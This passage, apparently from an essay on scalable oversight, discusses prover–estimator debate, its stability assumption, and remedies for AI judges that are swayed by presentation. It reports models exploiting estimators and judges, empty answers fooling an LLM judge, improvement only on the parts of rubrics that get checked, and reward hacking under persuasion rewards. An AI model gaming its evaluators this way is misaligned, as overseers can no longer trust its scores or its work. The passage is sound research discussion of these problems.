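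This undermines the theoretical case for debate. Irving and colleagues had shown that, with perfect play, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them takes an enormous amount of time. The result assumes the honest debater can always find the flaw in a false argument, but real debaters may lack the computing power to do so.

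Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed an answer in 2025, called prover–estimator debate. It proceeds as follows:

1. The prover makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims.
2. The estimator states how likely each smaller claim is to be true.
3. The prover picks the one where it thinks the estimator is most mistaken.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough to check.

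The estimator can now reject the false proof without finding the flaw. It can give each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being right, which is accurate on average, so the prover can't gain much by disputing any one step. But if the doubts are independent, the chance that all 100 steps hold is only 0.99^100, or about 37%.

However, the estimator might treat a sound 100-step proof the same way. To exclude such cases, the theory requires the prover's argument to be stable: small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not greatly change the probability of the main one. The 100-step proof fails this test because raising the probability of each step from 99% to 100% raises the probability of the conclusion from 37% to 100%. A conclusion supported by several separate lines of evidence could pass. The guarantee therefore covers only questions for which an honest prover can find a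 stable argument, and nobody knows how many important questions have one.

It also assumes that the estimator responds to the prover as well as possible, which training may not achieve. Guan and Hou trained two copies of a 1-billion-parameter model to play prover and estimator on reading questions. The models learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn in training, not just to the model's size. A trial with such a small model can't separate the two explanations, so it is weak evidence about how stronger models would do.

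### What each remedy changes

In the selection model, persuasion's share of the advantage depends only on the ratio of σ_Q to σ_P. Doubling the quality signal (σ_Q) on the harder task, from 0.3 to 0.6, lowers that share from 74% to 41%. Halving the judge's response to presentation (σ_P), from 0.5 to 0.25, has the same effect. A remedy that doubles both leaves the share at 74%.

The most direct way to strengthen the signal is to make more of the task checkable. A developer can run tests on a program, have a computer verify a proof, or split a report into claims that someone can look up. But the model may improve only on the parts that somebody checks, as it did under the incomplete rubrics in medicine and science. *RubricArmor* (2026) therefore tries to repair flaws in a rubric before training begins.

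Critics and debaters give the judge better evidence, but they also give it more statements that could sway it. Debate reduces persuasion's share of influence on the judge only if it strengthens the quality signal more than the effect of presentation. Kenton and colleagues' word limit probably worked because it limited the benefit of length but left room to point out an error. Rewarding a debater for changing someone's mind has the same weakness as any other incomplete criterion. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) traces reward hacking to rewards for belief change that don't specify how beliefs should change.

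Other remedies make the judge less responsive to presentation. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that retrained judges resisted the empty answers that had ruined the paper's training run. Rubric Dropout leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the model never has a fixed target to adapt to. These methods work best against known weaknesses. They can't give the judge information it lacks, and they may make it ignore good arguments too, as training against pressure may.

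The optimistic case for scalable oversight is that pointing out an error is often easier than avoiding one, and that critics improve along with the models they criticize, so judges don't have to keep up with those models on their own. Khan and colleagues' persuasive debaters and Kenton and colleagues' stable training runs both support this view. In Arcadia Alignment's programming test, selecting answers by the judge's score alone reduced accuracy, and adding a critic reversed that loss.

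Sceptics can reply that all three results come from tasks with known answers, where errors are usually definite enough for a critic to point out. A research plan may be bad without containing any such error. Kenton and colleagues themselves expect persuasive arguments to be harder to distinguish from sound ones on subjective tasks. They also think debate training will, by default, lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what the players can do.

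Researchers can't measure accuracy on tasks that nobody can check, but they can use tasks that experts can settle slowly and the judge can't settle at all, and withhold the experts' answers until training ends. Khan and colleagues approximated this by hiding stories from the judge, and Wen and colleagues by limiting the judge's time. These judges lacked the text or the time rather than the ability to understand the work, and lack of ability is the harder problem for oversight.
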